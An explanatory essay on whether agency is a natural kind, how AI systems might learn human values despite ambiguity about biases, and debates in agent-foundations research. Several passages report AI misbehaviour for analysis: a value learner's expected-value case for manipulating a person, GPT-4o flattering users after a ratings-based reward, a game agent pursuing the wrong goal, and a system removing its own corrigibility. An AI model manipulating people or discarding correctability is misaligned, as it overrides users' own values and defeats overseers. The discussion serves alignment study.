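The philosopher SJ Beard argues that agency is not a natural kind. Human behaviour comes from a mix of impulses, desires, emotions and rules of thumb, and "agent" is a construct that helps us make sense of it. Beard models this view on Derek Parfit's account of personal identity. Parfit held that questions about whether someone is still the same person are really questions about other facts, such as how much of their memory and character has survived. Once we know those facts, there is nothing further to find out. Similarly, Beard thinks questions about a system's agency are really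 questions about how it makes decisions and acts on them. "Agent" is a good summary of the answers for the people we deal with every day, but it could mislead us about other systems.

Beard's main worry is that if agency is a natural kind, it seems to have an essence. If that essence is maximising utility, humans look like failed agents, and it becomes easy to assume that more advanced systems will come closer to the ideal. Beard would rather treat agency as something that emerges from simpler processes, such as maintaining a boundary and modelling oneself, and that could keep developing without approaching any ideal.

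Commenters objected to Beard's standard, which requires either a clear boundary or a clear property that everything has to some degree. One appealed to a view associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine, that a concept is acceptable if it is useful in science. He argued that agency meets this test as well as many other biological concepts do, and that Beard's stricter test might rule out too many of them. Species, for example, can interbreed and have blurred boundaries. Beard granted that what we consider clear depends partly on our interests, so "natural kind" is probably not a natural kind either. Another commenter thought that evolution makes agency a natural concept, at least for organisms that can move, sense and handle things, though he agreed that the perfect utility maximiser is a drastic idealisation.

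Chai and Railton offer a way to treat agency as a kind without appealing to an ideal. They say their seven capacities form a "functional kind", meaning that the capacities work together to let a system do something, such as pursue a goal over time in varied circumstances. For example, a system learns by comparing what happened with what it expected, and it can form those expectations only if it represents its surroundings and has goals. A sponge larva has only a precursor of a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A grain of sand in the current might follow the same path without doing any of this. A motion-sensitive light switch has a fixed response to one stimulus, which Chai and Railton don't regard as much agency.

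Whether agency is a kind like gold depends on how reliably its capacities occur together. They mostly do in animals, because early organisms had to solve the problems of survival and reproduction with whatever capacities they had. They separate more easily in machines: a language model with frozen weights can plan during a conversation but learn nothing lasting from it. If we can't infer the other capacities from one of them, the word "agent" covers several different things. One commenter on Beard's post wrote that "Agents₁ can be agents₂ without being agents₃," using subscripts to mark the different senses of the word.

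None of this settles whether humans are agents. There can be a fact about that even if agency isn't a natural kind. Money isn't a natural kind, but there is a fact about whether a particular banknote is money.

### Acting for a reason

Most philosophers of action start from the difference between what a person does (raising an arm) and what merely happens to them (the arm jerking), rather than from utility. On the standard account, which owes most to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, an agent is something that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally means acting for a reason. In Davidson's version, the reason is a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it, and the two cause the action.

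Desire does not always lead to action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Anscombe's remark that trying to get something is the "primitive sign" of wanting it, but adds that someone can want a mango without trying to get one, perhaps because she has none at home and does not feel like going to the shop. The most widely held theory of desire therefore identifies a desire with a disposition to act, which may never lead to action.

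Davidson's account also answers part of Steiner's argument. In his 1963 example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one event, which is intentional under the first three but not the fourth. The event only has to be intentional under at least one description to be an action, so we can call the man an agent without finding a single true description.

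The causal requirement also distinguishes the reasons a person acted on from other reasons they had. Suppose someone goes to the kitchen, where there are crisps to eat and a stove to check. Either reason would make sense of the trip, but the person may have gone because of only one. On this account, there is a fact about which one it was, even though an observer who knew only the person's path could not tell.

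Irrational people are still agents on this view. Davidson (1970) described a man who remembers in bed that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He judges that, all things considered, he would do better to stay there, but he gets up and brushes them. He acts against his own judgement, but he does it for a reason, which is that brushing protects his teeth. Similarly, a student in Tversky's experiment could have a reason for each choice in a circle, and so act intentionally while violating an axiom.

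The account has two well-known difficulties. One is that the right desire and belief can cause the right movement in the wrong way. In another of Davidson's examples, a climber is holding a second man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go intentionally. Davidson doubted that anyone could state exactly what kind of causation is needed, so the standard account isn't close to being a mathematical definition.

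The other difficulty is that the standard account still relies on rationality, though at a different point. Davidson held that we can work out what someone believes and wants only by assuming that they are largely consistent. We can make sense of one lapse if the rest of a person's behaviour is sensible, but if nothing they did fitted with anything else, we would have no grounds for attributing reasons to them. The whole pattern of someone's beliefs, wants and actions must therefore be roughly rational, and the standard account shares with Steiner the problem of how to choose when several patterns fit.

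A thermostat registers the temperature but lacks reasons on this account. In 1999 the philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain why. When a thermostat's metal strip bends, it turns on the furnace because somebody wired it that way. A bird that eats a monarch butterfly and vomits will afterwards avoid butterflies that look like monarchs. The part of its brain that registers a butterfly's appearance now controls what the bird does because of what it registers and what happened last time. Dretske placed the origin of agency in this kind of learning, so people easily qualify as agents.

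### The verdicts side by side

In the table below, S marks a verdict that the authors of a definition give themselves, and I marks one inferred from the definition.

| Definition or test | Rock | Thermostat | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises some utility function over histories | Yes (I) | Yes (I) | Yes (I) |
| Satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for ordinary outcomes | No preferences to test (I) | No preferences to test (I) | Not strictly (I) |
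| Is worth predicting from beliefs and desires (Dennett) | No (I) | In a minimal sense (S) | Yes (S) |
| Is better described as an agent than as a device (Orseau and colleagues) | No (I) | Borderline (I) | Yes (I) |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MacDermott and colleagues) | Zero (I) | Above zero for room temperature (I) | Above zero for many goals (I) |
| Is uniquely optimal for some imagined world and goal (McGregor and colleagues) | Yes (I) | Yes (I) | Only if deterministic (I) |
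| Would adapt if its actions had different effects (Kenton and colleagues) | No (S) | Not without its designers (S) | Yes (S) |
| Tends towards a small target set (Flint) | Yes, if it rolls into a valley (I) | Yes, together with the room (I) | Yes, together with the surroundings (S) |
| Maintains itself and acts by its own norms (Barandiaran and colleagues) | No (I) | No (I) | Yes (I) |
| Needs information about its surroundings to survive (Kolchinsky and Wolpert) | No (I) | Depends on the boundary (I) | Yes (I) |
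| Changes how it processes information, as a minimum for agency | No (I) | No (S) | Yes (I) |
| Has both plasticity and empowerment | No (I) | Yes (I) | Yes (I) |
| Meets four conditions relative to a frame (Abel and colleagues) | Depends on the frame (S) | Depends on the frame (S) | Depends on the frame (I) |

Most of the disagreement is about the thermostat, and informal judgements about it differ too. *The Road to Wanting*, from the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes "wantlike" behaviour to thermostats and amoebas but not to rocks. Steiner thinks thermostats and people both lack true wants.

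People clearly fall short only on the test of strict consistency. They pass tests based on prediction, adaptation and self-maintenance, and these tests share few assumptions. This is some evidence that people count as agents across reasonable frames, which is the kind of verdict Abel and colleagues' theory would need. But researchers usually reject a definition that leaves people out, so the evidence isn't independent. Most of the entries for people are also inferences. Researchers have calculated these scores for triangles on grids, simulated mice and small networks, but calculating one for a whole person would require a list of everything the person can sense, do and want.

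## Can human values be learned without a settled account of agency?

Value learning is the programme of having an AI system infer what people value instead of having programmers specify it by hand. If several descriptions of a person's wants fit the same behaviour, as Steiner argued, the system needs some way to choose among them.

Inferring people's values from their behavior also requires a model of how they get from what they value to what they do. Suppose somebody loses a chess game by giving away their queen. If we assume that they play perfectly, they must have wanted to lose, but if we assume that they sometimes overlook threats, they probably wanted to win. Our conclusion about what they wanted depends on what we assume about their skill.

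A system could avoid the question by copying what people do, but it would also copy their mistakes, such as the chess player's giving away a queen. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that copying is often not enough, because an AI system may have to do better than the person it learned from or act in situations where nobody has shown it what to do.

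### What an 80 percent choice reveals

Researchers usually allow for mistakes by assuming that a person chooses option A over option B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r_A − r_B))).

Here r_A and r_B are how much the person values each option. This model is called logistic or Boltzmann-rational choice, and β measures how reliably the person chooses the option they value more, as it did for MacDermott and colleagues' mouse.

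Suppose someone picks tea over coffee 80 percent of the time. Then

β · (r_tea − r_coffee) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

The choices determine this product but neither of its factors. A β of 1 with a value difference of 1.39 fits the choices, and so does a β of 2 with a difference of 0.69. A β of −1 with a difference of −1.39 also fits, which would mean that the person prefers coffee but usually picks the option they value less.

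Not knowing the size of β is often harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a learner who assumes the wrong positive β still recovers the person's reward function, but on a different scale, which leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. The scale matters when a system must weigh one person's preferences against another's. Suppose Ann picks tea over coffee 80 percent of the time, Ben picks coffee over tea 95 percent of the time, and their office can afford only one machine. If Ann and Ben have the same β, Ben's preference is about twice as strong, at 2.94 against 1.39, and the office should buy the coffee machine. If Ben chooses more reliably, with a β three times Ann's, his preference is only 0.98 on Ann's scale, and the office should buy the tea machine.

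Getting the sign of β wrong is worse, because the system would then work against the person. Nearly everyone sensibly assumes that β is positive, but no number of observed choices can confirm it.

### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann extend this ambiguity to everything a person does. They represent the person's values as a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and the person's behaviour as a policy π. A planner p turns R into π, and includes all the person's skills, biases and blind spots. The learner has to find a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π.

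Even if the learner already knows the person's complete policy π, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, every reward function is still possible, because some planner returns π whatever reward function it is given. Any planner and reward function that together produce π also have an opposite pair that fits equally well. The opposite pair reverses the sign of every reward and uses a planner that reverses the signs back before doing what the original planner does.

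For example, suppose someone buys cigarettes every day and says they would like to stop. The table shows four ways to split their behaviour.

| Reading | Planner | Reward function | How to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Plans fairly well but gives in to cravings | Health matters more than smoking | Help them stop |
| Fully rational | Always takes the best action | 1 for whatever they do, 0 for anything else | Leave them alone |
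| Fully anti-rational | Always takes the worst action | −1 for whatever they do, 0 for anything else | Prevent everything they do |
| Indifferent | Does the same thing whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | Nothing helps or harms |

The fully rational reading uses the same trick as Shah's utility function.

If a learner can't rule out any reward function, no policy is guaranteed to avoid a large loss. Suppose an assistant has to open one of two doors for someone without knowing which one they want. If it picks a door, it may choose the wrong one and cause the greatest possible loss. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to half of that, and no other method can guarantee less. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the more general theorem that for any policy, there is some reward function under which the loss is at least half the worst possible.

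In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, researchers can reduce the ambiguity by watching an optimal agent in more environments. That doesn't help here, because the learner already knows what the person would do in all of them.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor doesn't rule out the odd readings, even though they look contrived. They measure simplicity by description length.

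Suppose the shortest program for the person's policy is a million bits long. Suppose also that applying a planner to a reward function takes at most 100 bits, and so does building any of the three odd readings from a policy. Applying the planner to the reward function in any pair that fits gives us the policy, so no such pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits. Each odd reading takes at most 1,000,100 bits, so it is within 200 bits of the shortest possible pair. Reversing the signs in the intended reading also adds very few bits.

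The argument assumes a programming language in which these steps are short. Somebody could design a language, like one of Leike and Hutter's reference machines, in which the single symbol "0" stands for the intended reading. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, which again leaves open what counts as reasonable. They also show that adding a penalty for computing time doesn't remove the problem.

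A difference of 200 bits can matter a great deal, even though it is small compared with a million. If each extra bit halves a reading's prior probability, a reading that is 10 bits shorter is 1,024 times as likely. So the proof does not rule out that the intended reading is slightly shorter than its rivals and therefore much more likely.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the intended reading is longer because it has to specify how far the person falls short of their own values in every situation, but they offer this as a conjecture. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended reading would have to specify how much of each price was due to this bias. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Tversky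 asked people about Allais's gambles in 1974, respondents gave different answers about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The intended reading therefore contains information about the person judging the behaviour as well as about the behaviour itself.

An account of agency would help here. If the brain stored values in one part and made plans in another, a short description of the boundary between them might be enough to specify the intended interpretation. If values are spread across many parts that sometimes conflict, as in one of the models Steiner proposed, the description would be much longer.

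### Assumptions that would settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions, but they can be modest.

Suppose the menu listed tea first when the person picked it 80 percent of the time. When the menu lists coffee first, they pick tea only 60 percent of the time. Let d be the difference in value between tea and coffee, and b the pull of being listed first. Then

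β·d + b = 1.39

β·d − b = 0.41.

It follows that β·d = 0.90 and b = 0.49, so if the order had no effect, the person would pick tea 71 percent of the time. Here we remove b because we treat the effect of order as a bias. If b instead came from a friend who was drinking tea on some days and coffee on others, the arithmetic would be the same, but we wouldn't remove b, because wanting to share a pot with a friend is a good reason to choose tea.

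Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can also help us learn their values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice stays in, and two opposite goals could explain why. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that he will probably win.

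If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we might see that she works out her odds of winning from the cards and stays in when they are above 50 percent. We would then conclude that she wants money, but only if we knew which part of the procedure represents her odds. In a program, we might learn this from the variable names, but brains have no such labels.

A system that acts on what it has learned also needs assumptions about influence, because a person's complete policy includes what they do when somebody manipulates them. Suppose a system is 99 percent sure that it has understood a person's values. By those values, leaving the person alone scores 10 and manipulating them into a new habit scores 5. The system gives a 1 percent chance to a second reading, in which the person really wants the new habit and manipulating them into it scores 1,000. Manipulation then has an expected score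 of 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 14.95, so the system chooses it. To prevent this, the designers have to decide which changes in behaviour reveal a person's values and which override them.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) says that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. Value learning therefore has to work with models of people that are partly wrong.

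*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how much error the three standard models of human behavior can tolerate. One assumes that people always act optimally, and it tolerates no error. The Boltzmann model tolerates more, and correctly identifies the best policies if the person has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best ones. But it ranks all policies correctly only if the sole mistake is the value of β. The third model, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, likewise ranks all policies correctly only if the sole mistake is the size of that bonus.

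Suppose someone likes restaurant X best, then Y, then Z, but Z has the brightest sign. As a result, they visit X 60 percent of the time, Y 10 percent and Z 30 percent. A learner using the Boltzmann model correctly infers that X is their favourite, but wrongly ranks Z above Y. If the sign were bright enough to draw them to Z 60 percent of the time, the learner would wrongly infer that Z is their favourite.

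Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then measured the error on a scale from 0 to 1. An error of 0 means the inferred reward function ranks all policies in the same order as the person's real one, 1 means it ranks them in the opposite order, and about 0.5 means the two rankings are roughly unrelated.

They proved that in the worst case, a tiny error in the observed behaviour can push the error in the reward function almost to 1. This applies to any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward. For example, if tea is worth 0.01 more than coffee and β is 1, the person picks tea 50.25 percent of the time. If coffee is worth 0.01 more, they pick tea 49.75 percent of the time. We would need about 160,000 choices to tell these cases apart with reasonable confidence. If the person is almost indifferent, confusing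 the two does little harm. But they may instead be choosing carelessly about something that matters to them, and we can't tell which from the choices.

Two further theorems show that a learner that is even slightly wrong about how much people discount the future, or about what their actions do, can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

A learner that misjudges how much a borrower discounts the future can infer a dislike of borrowing that the borrower doesn't have. Suppose a borrower values $1,000 next year as much as $910 today, so they don't care whether they take a loan that pays $910 now and costs $1,000 next year. If the learner assumes that $1,000 next year is worth $900 to them today, it calculates that the loan is worth $10 to them and concludes from their indifference that they dislike borrowing by $10. If the loan were a thousand times as large, the inferred dislike would be too, and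 it could outweigh everything else in the inferred reward function. Similarly, someone may be indifferent to a $1,000 bet on a fair coin. A learner that assumes they have a 51% chance of winning will conclude that they dislike betting by $20.

These are worst cases that depend on large amounts almost cancelling. Skalse and Abate suggest that we might avoid some of them by ruling out certain reward functions in advance, as long as we don't rule out the person's real one.

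Experimental results are more encouraging. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), by Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan, also proves that a tiny error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. But in experiments with several biases and different environments, the error in the reward consistently fell as the assumed model came closer to the actual behaviour. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measured this error by the numerical distance between reward functions, which can be small even when two functions rank everything in opposite orders, as with the values of 0.01 in the tea example.

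In 2021 Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan simulated people with a range of biases. They found that inferring a person's rewards with the wrong model of their biases could be worse than not learning from the person at all. With the right model, though, a biased person could reveal more than a perfectly rational one. Someone who always picks the better option reveals only the order of their preferences. If they instead pick tea over coffee 80 percent of the time and tea over water 95 percent of the time, their choices also reveal how much more they value tea than each alternative.

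The theorems and the experiments are compatible, because ordinary biases are not chosen to do as much damage as possible. This is less reassuring with a powerful optimiser, which may seek out situations where the inferred reward is much too high. *Inferring Transferable Rewards* proves that its method can learn a reward function that works about as well in new environments as the one behind the demonstrator's behaviour, but if the demonstrator is mistaken about the goal, more demonstrations won't correct the mistake.

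### Training on human comparisons

Developers already use logistic choice to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between two answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score, so that the logistic formula with a fixed β predicts people's choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

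This has worked well in practice. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. So a crude model of choice is enough to extract much of the useful information in people's comparisons.

But this success doesn't show that people choose as the formula assumes. Training can improve a language model as long as the scores rank answers roughly as people would, and many different planners would produce the same ranking. Developers also usually test the model by having people compare answers again, so a bias in both the training and the test looks like an improvement. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. The company later said that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably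 contributed, since such ratings can favour agreeable answers.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested what happens when most of the comparisons are biased. They took questions designed to trigger well-known biases, paired a biased answer to each with an unbiased one, and simulated people who chose the biased answer more often. With three biased choices for every unbiased one, the formula gives β · (r_biased − r_unbiased) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Using a different fixed β only rescales the difference, so the biased answer always scores higher.

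Horter and colleagues therefore gave each comparison its own β. A language model estimated the probability that the chosen answer was biased, and a higher probability gave a lower β. For example, if each biased choice gets a β of 0.02 and an unbiased one gets 0.98, three biased choices start with a combined influence of 0.06, compared with 0.98 for one unbiased choice. The table shows how often the trained models gave the unbiased answer to 2,900 test questions from the larger of two datasets.

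| Biased choices for each unbiased one | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the model gave the unbiased answer 42.4 percent of the time. With three biased choices for each unbiased one, other fixed values of β did about as badly as β = 1.

The improvement depended on how well the judge recognised each type of bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types it recognised more than 85 percent of the time, but by at most one point for the four it recognised less than 55 percent of the time. The researchers had also corrected the judge using 20 labelled examples of each bias.

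The method therefore adds a normative assumption through the judge and those labels. This assumption is fairly safe for questions with correct answers. For example, a woman cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The assumption is much less safe for a question such as whether to forgive a brother, where the judge might treat an unusual value as a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism.

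Another approach is to change how people make comparisons so that their choices fit the formula better. In 2025 Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried showing people the quantities that a model of choice relies on, training people to follow the model, and rewording the question. All three brought people's choices closer to the model, but somebody still has to decide which model people ought to follow.

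### Learning the biases as well

If we don't know a person's biases, we could try to learn them along with the person's values. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, and trained a neural network to model how they plan. In one version, the network first saw behaviour for which the researchers knew the rewards. In another, it started as a nearly rational planner, then adjusted to fit the behaviour. The researchers found some benefit but serious practical problems, partly because the network planned imprecisely. Both versions avoid the result of Armstrong and Mindermann by adding an assumption, either that we know what people want in some tasks or that people are close to rational.

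More recent work addresses particular faults in how people demonstrate tasks. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) considers people who attend to some features of a task and neglect others. Someone showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee might hold it level but forget to keep it away from a laptop. The method directs the person's attention to the neglected features and asks for more demonstrations. It assigns different levels of reliability to the demonstrations given before and after this request, but assumes that the person's values are the same in both.

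*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the common assumption that a person's policy stays fixed. Someone new to a town may try six cafés before settling on one, so their first few visits reveal little about what they like. The paper makes a weaker assumption about the person than noisy optimality, but it still tries to infer a reward function from their changing behaviour.

### Statements, corrections and self-descriptions

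People also reveal what they value by talking and by correcting mistakes. In 2020 Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Dragan proposed treating all such feedback as a choice. Someone who switches off a robot, for example, has chosen to stop it rather than let it continue. The same logistic formula then applies to demonstrations, corrections and statements.

To infer a person's preferences from their choices, the learner has to know which options the person was choosing among. If a shopper buys cheddar because they didn't notice the brie, a learner who thinks the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper prefers cheddar. Rachel Freedman and colleagues showed that such mistakes can be catastrophic.

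Statements help in the case of the smoker, who keeps buying cigarettes but says they want to quit. Formally, though, speech is just more behaviour, and the fully anti-rational reading still fits if the smoker always says the opposite of what they mean. We rule that reading out by assuming that people are usually sincere, a normative assumption that nearly everyone already makes. Even sincere statements can mislead, since someone may promise to give up smoking mainly because making the promise feels good.

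Steiner suggests having the system learn how people model one another. It would describe people's desires and beliefs as people do, without assuming that any one description is uniquely true. This requires the least from a theory of agency, because people only have to treat one another as agents. Armstrong and Mindermann provide some support by pointing out that people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity.

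However, in 1984 the psychologist Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so a designer would have to decide whose explanations the system should learn. Steiner also expects these descriptions to fail when a system optimises hard and creates situations unlike any people are used to.

John Wentworth replied to Steiner that "human values" could still refer to something definite. If he wrote a utility function into a robot, an engineer studying its circuits might attribute a different goal to it. But "the utility function I wrote into the robot" would still refer to one thing, because the phrase belongs to Wentworth's own model of the world, which fixes the level of description. The example works because he knows what he wrote. A speaker may have only a vague idea of what "what I value" refers to, and how to find out remains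 unsolved.

### Norms and narrow tasks

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that human preferences are the wrong target for AI alignment. They say that a preference ordering leaves out much of what people mean by words such as "kind" or "fair", and that some values can't be measured against each other. They propose aligning an AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that are negotiated by the people it affects. An accountant similarly follows professional rules without knowing what each client ultimately wants from life.

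This removes the need for a complete reward function, but the system still has to interpret people. An accountant, for example, has to understand what a client is asking for, whether the client has consented, and what would harm the client. The negotiation also requires people who can give reasons and keep agreements. They have to be agents in roughly Davidson's sense, but they don't have to maximise anything.

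A system may also need to learn only what matters for one task. A robot that loads a dishwasher has to know that people want their plates clean and unbroken, but not how they feel about retirement. Some of the results on misspecification don't apply to certain narrow tasks. Skalse and Abate point out that if a reward function rewards only one kind of event, a wrong discount rate doesn't change which policies are best.

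The protection lasts only while the task stays the same. They also prove that none of the three standard models can guarantee a reward function that identifies the best policies after the effects of actions change, even if the model of the person is exactly right. For example, someone's daily walk to work along the river doesn't show whether they like the river or just want the shortest route, and the difference starts to matter when the path closes and they need another route.

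## Can research on agent foundations proceed without a definition?

Developers train language models on human comparisons without defining what an agent is. Researchers in agent foundations disagree about whether their field can also proceed without a definition.

### What "pursue" has to mean

Many arguments about AI risk include the premise that advanced AI systems will pursue goals. If pursuing a goal only means having a policy that is the best one for some goal, the premise is trivial, because every deterministic system meets that condition, including the twitching robot. If it requires adapting when the system's actions have different effects, a system with a frozen policy often doesn't qualify. If it requires storing a goal and using it to choose actions, the premise is about the system's internal workings, and the theorems on world models don't settle whether it is true. Two people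 could therefore agree on everything a future system does and still disagree about whether it pursues goals.

Rohin Shah raised a related problem in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. He accepts the stance as an account of what people ordinarily mean by an agent, but doesn't think it can support arguments for AI risk. The prediction in those arguments is that a system will do something catastrophic after deployment that it never did before, and the usual explanation is that it will be an agent with the wrong goal. But if "agent" only means that we can predict the system from its goals, we still need to know why predictions that held in the circumstances we have observed, none of which involved human extinction, should hold in new ones.

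An experiment from 2022 illustrates the gap. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. During training, "it wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the end" had predicted the same moves, so by Bayes' rule

P(coin | behaviour) / P(end | behaviour) = P(coin) / P(end).

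However long an observer had watched the training, the odds between the two goals would have stayed where they started.

Another commenter replied to Shah that we can require a description in terms of goals to keep working in new situations. To build such a description, we would need assumptions about the system's architecture and what its training favours. Shah had listed much the same evidence, so they mostly disagree about whether that evidence supplements the intentional stance or replaces it. Either way, Shah's objection counts against any definition based only on past behaviour. A definition that required a stored goal would do better, because the same mechanism could keep operating after deployment, but we would still have to find out whether the stored goal was the coin or the end of the level.

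### Working on one confusion at a time

People in agent foundations often say "we are confused about agency", usually as a reason to delay AI development until mathematicians have done more work. The essay *We are confused about agency* gives a probability of about 65 percent that "confused" is the wrong word for the state of the field. Confusion is worse than ignorance, because a confused person lacks even the concepts needed to ask the right questions.

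One reason to think research on agent foundations can proceed without a definition is that statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already describe agency formally and share concepts such as probability. Another is an analogy with life. All living things evolved, most carry DNA, and thermodynamics limits them all, but they also use many different mechanisms. Agency may be similarly complicated, with several general principles but no single one that explains it.

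The essay recommends naming particular confusions that matter for safety:

- What would it mean for a powerful learning system to have knowledge that people can actually read?
- What would it mean for one system to reliably let another correct it? Researchers call this property corrigibility.

Researchers can make progress on questions like these with partial theories. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about preferences over lotteries, and the theorems on world models are about policies with low regret. Their proofs hold whether or not we call the chooser an agent.

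One commenter objected that the essay's complaint is really about expected utility theory, whose anomalies suggest that a better theory could be found. The commenter noted that physicists before Einstein could also have said they had many useful equations about space and time. The essay's author replied that expected utility works well for ideal agents, and that nothing guarantees an equally clean theory for agents with limited computing power.

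A third participant argued that a theory of limited agents should at least turn into the ideal theory as the limits disappear. Relativity's formula for momentum, mv/√(1 − v²/c²), similarly approaches Newton's mv at low speeds. For a train moving at 30 metres per second, the two differ by only about five parts in a thousand trillion. A clean theory of limited agents would have to meet the participant's condition, but that is no reason to think such a theory exists.

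Biology provides a better argument for the slogan. Nobody had thought of natural selection when Linnaeus classified species in the eighteenth century, yet a naturalist could have claimed afterward that biology had its basic concepts. One commenter guessed that even biologists in 2026 lack some fundamental concepts. A large literature is therefore weak evidence that no central idea is missing. Still, Darwin used facts that earlier naturalists had collected without knowing about natural selection, and biologists later worked out heredity without agreeing on a definition of life.

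The same commenter made a more serious objection to studying corrigibility separately. A powerful system may rewrite itself and remove its willingness to accept correction, so we may need to understand minds in general to know which parts of a mind will last. The essay's author replied that it is a mistake to aim at "what a mind is" when the target is "what trust is". Designing one predictable system can also be easier than checking arbitrary ones. For example, programmers can write a program together with a proof that it works, although no method can verify every program.

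This reply is convincing for systems that people design piece by piece. But developers train large neural networks rather than writing their rules, so they are more like someone checking a stranger's program.

### Momentum or fitness?

Whether to look for a general definition depends partly on whether there is a simple theory to find. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki entry on the dispute, Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018. He used it for the view that reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness.

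Biologists need the concept of fitness, but they don't expect a short equation for it like the one for momentum, which is mass times velocity. They can't calculate an animal's fitness from a few basic traits, because a thick coat that helps in one climate is a burden in another. A full account of fitness would have to describe the whole animal and its surroundings.

At the time, Ngo doubted that intelligence was like momentum, a doubt closely tied to his doubts about agent foundations. He described an argument with a friend about whether people can live with contradictions in their moral preferences. The friend said that living with them was like having an intuition that 51 is prime and accepting it as an axiom. Ngo thought morality was more like taste in food. People may want their tastes to be consistent, but if those tastes are strong enough, they may just put up with the inconsistency.

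He later decided that the core disagreement was about how much studying the limiting case of unlimited intelligence helps us understand the AI systems we are worried about. Chess shows why it could help with some questions and not others. If several moves preserve a draw, a perfect player has no reason to prefer one, so we can't use a theory of perfect play to predict which of them a club player will choose, although it does imply that the club player won't beat the perfect one. An ideal theory of agency might similarly identify limits on real systems without describing how they work.

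According to the wiki entry, the people involved don't all agree on what they are arguing about. One critic of Ngo's post wrote that becoming a thorough anti-realist would barely change their view of how important the mathematical research is.

Another reader defended realism with a story about two groups trying to explain how planets move. The first group assumes that planets move in circles. The second says that nature is too messy for simple rules. The first is wrong about circles, but its successors discover the real orbits because they keep proposing models and correcting them. Ngo answered that planets are unusually easy to describe mathematically. If the two groups were studying what makes people happy or which companies succeed, Ngo argued, the second could learn a great deal from experiments while the first wrote elegant equations based on unjustified simplifications.

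In a reply to Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), Ngo wrote that he now holds something very close to the view he had criticised, and that researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He is looking for a theory of intelligent agency that applies at every scale, from the parts of a mind to whole societies. One sceptic expects such a theory to explain some things, such as why a company can plan ten years ahead only if no rival can bankrupt it sooner, but doubts that it would explain how millions of people cooperate to build a country with a space programme.

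Realists could win this argument by producing the theory. Anti-realists can't win it as decisively, because a theory could exist even if researchers fail to find it for a long time.

### Whiteboards and experiments

Alex Altair, who proposed looking for agent structure in short programs, leads Dovetail, a research group that uses mathematics to study the nature of AI agents. In his 2025 post, he describes agent foundations as somewhere between mathematics and science. It concerns something in the real world, but its methods are almost entirely mathematical, and researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study. He spends his time reading mathematics and trying to state and prove theorems.

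Altair can't think of an experiment that would help with his current work. Powerful agents don't exist yet, he says, and building one to study would be too dangerous. He also thinks existing AI models don't display what he wants to understand. In his view, researchers already have enough information about agents but don't understand it well enough.

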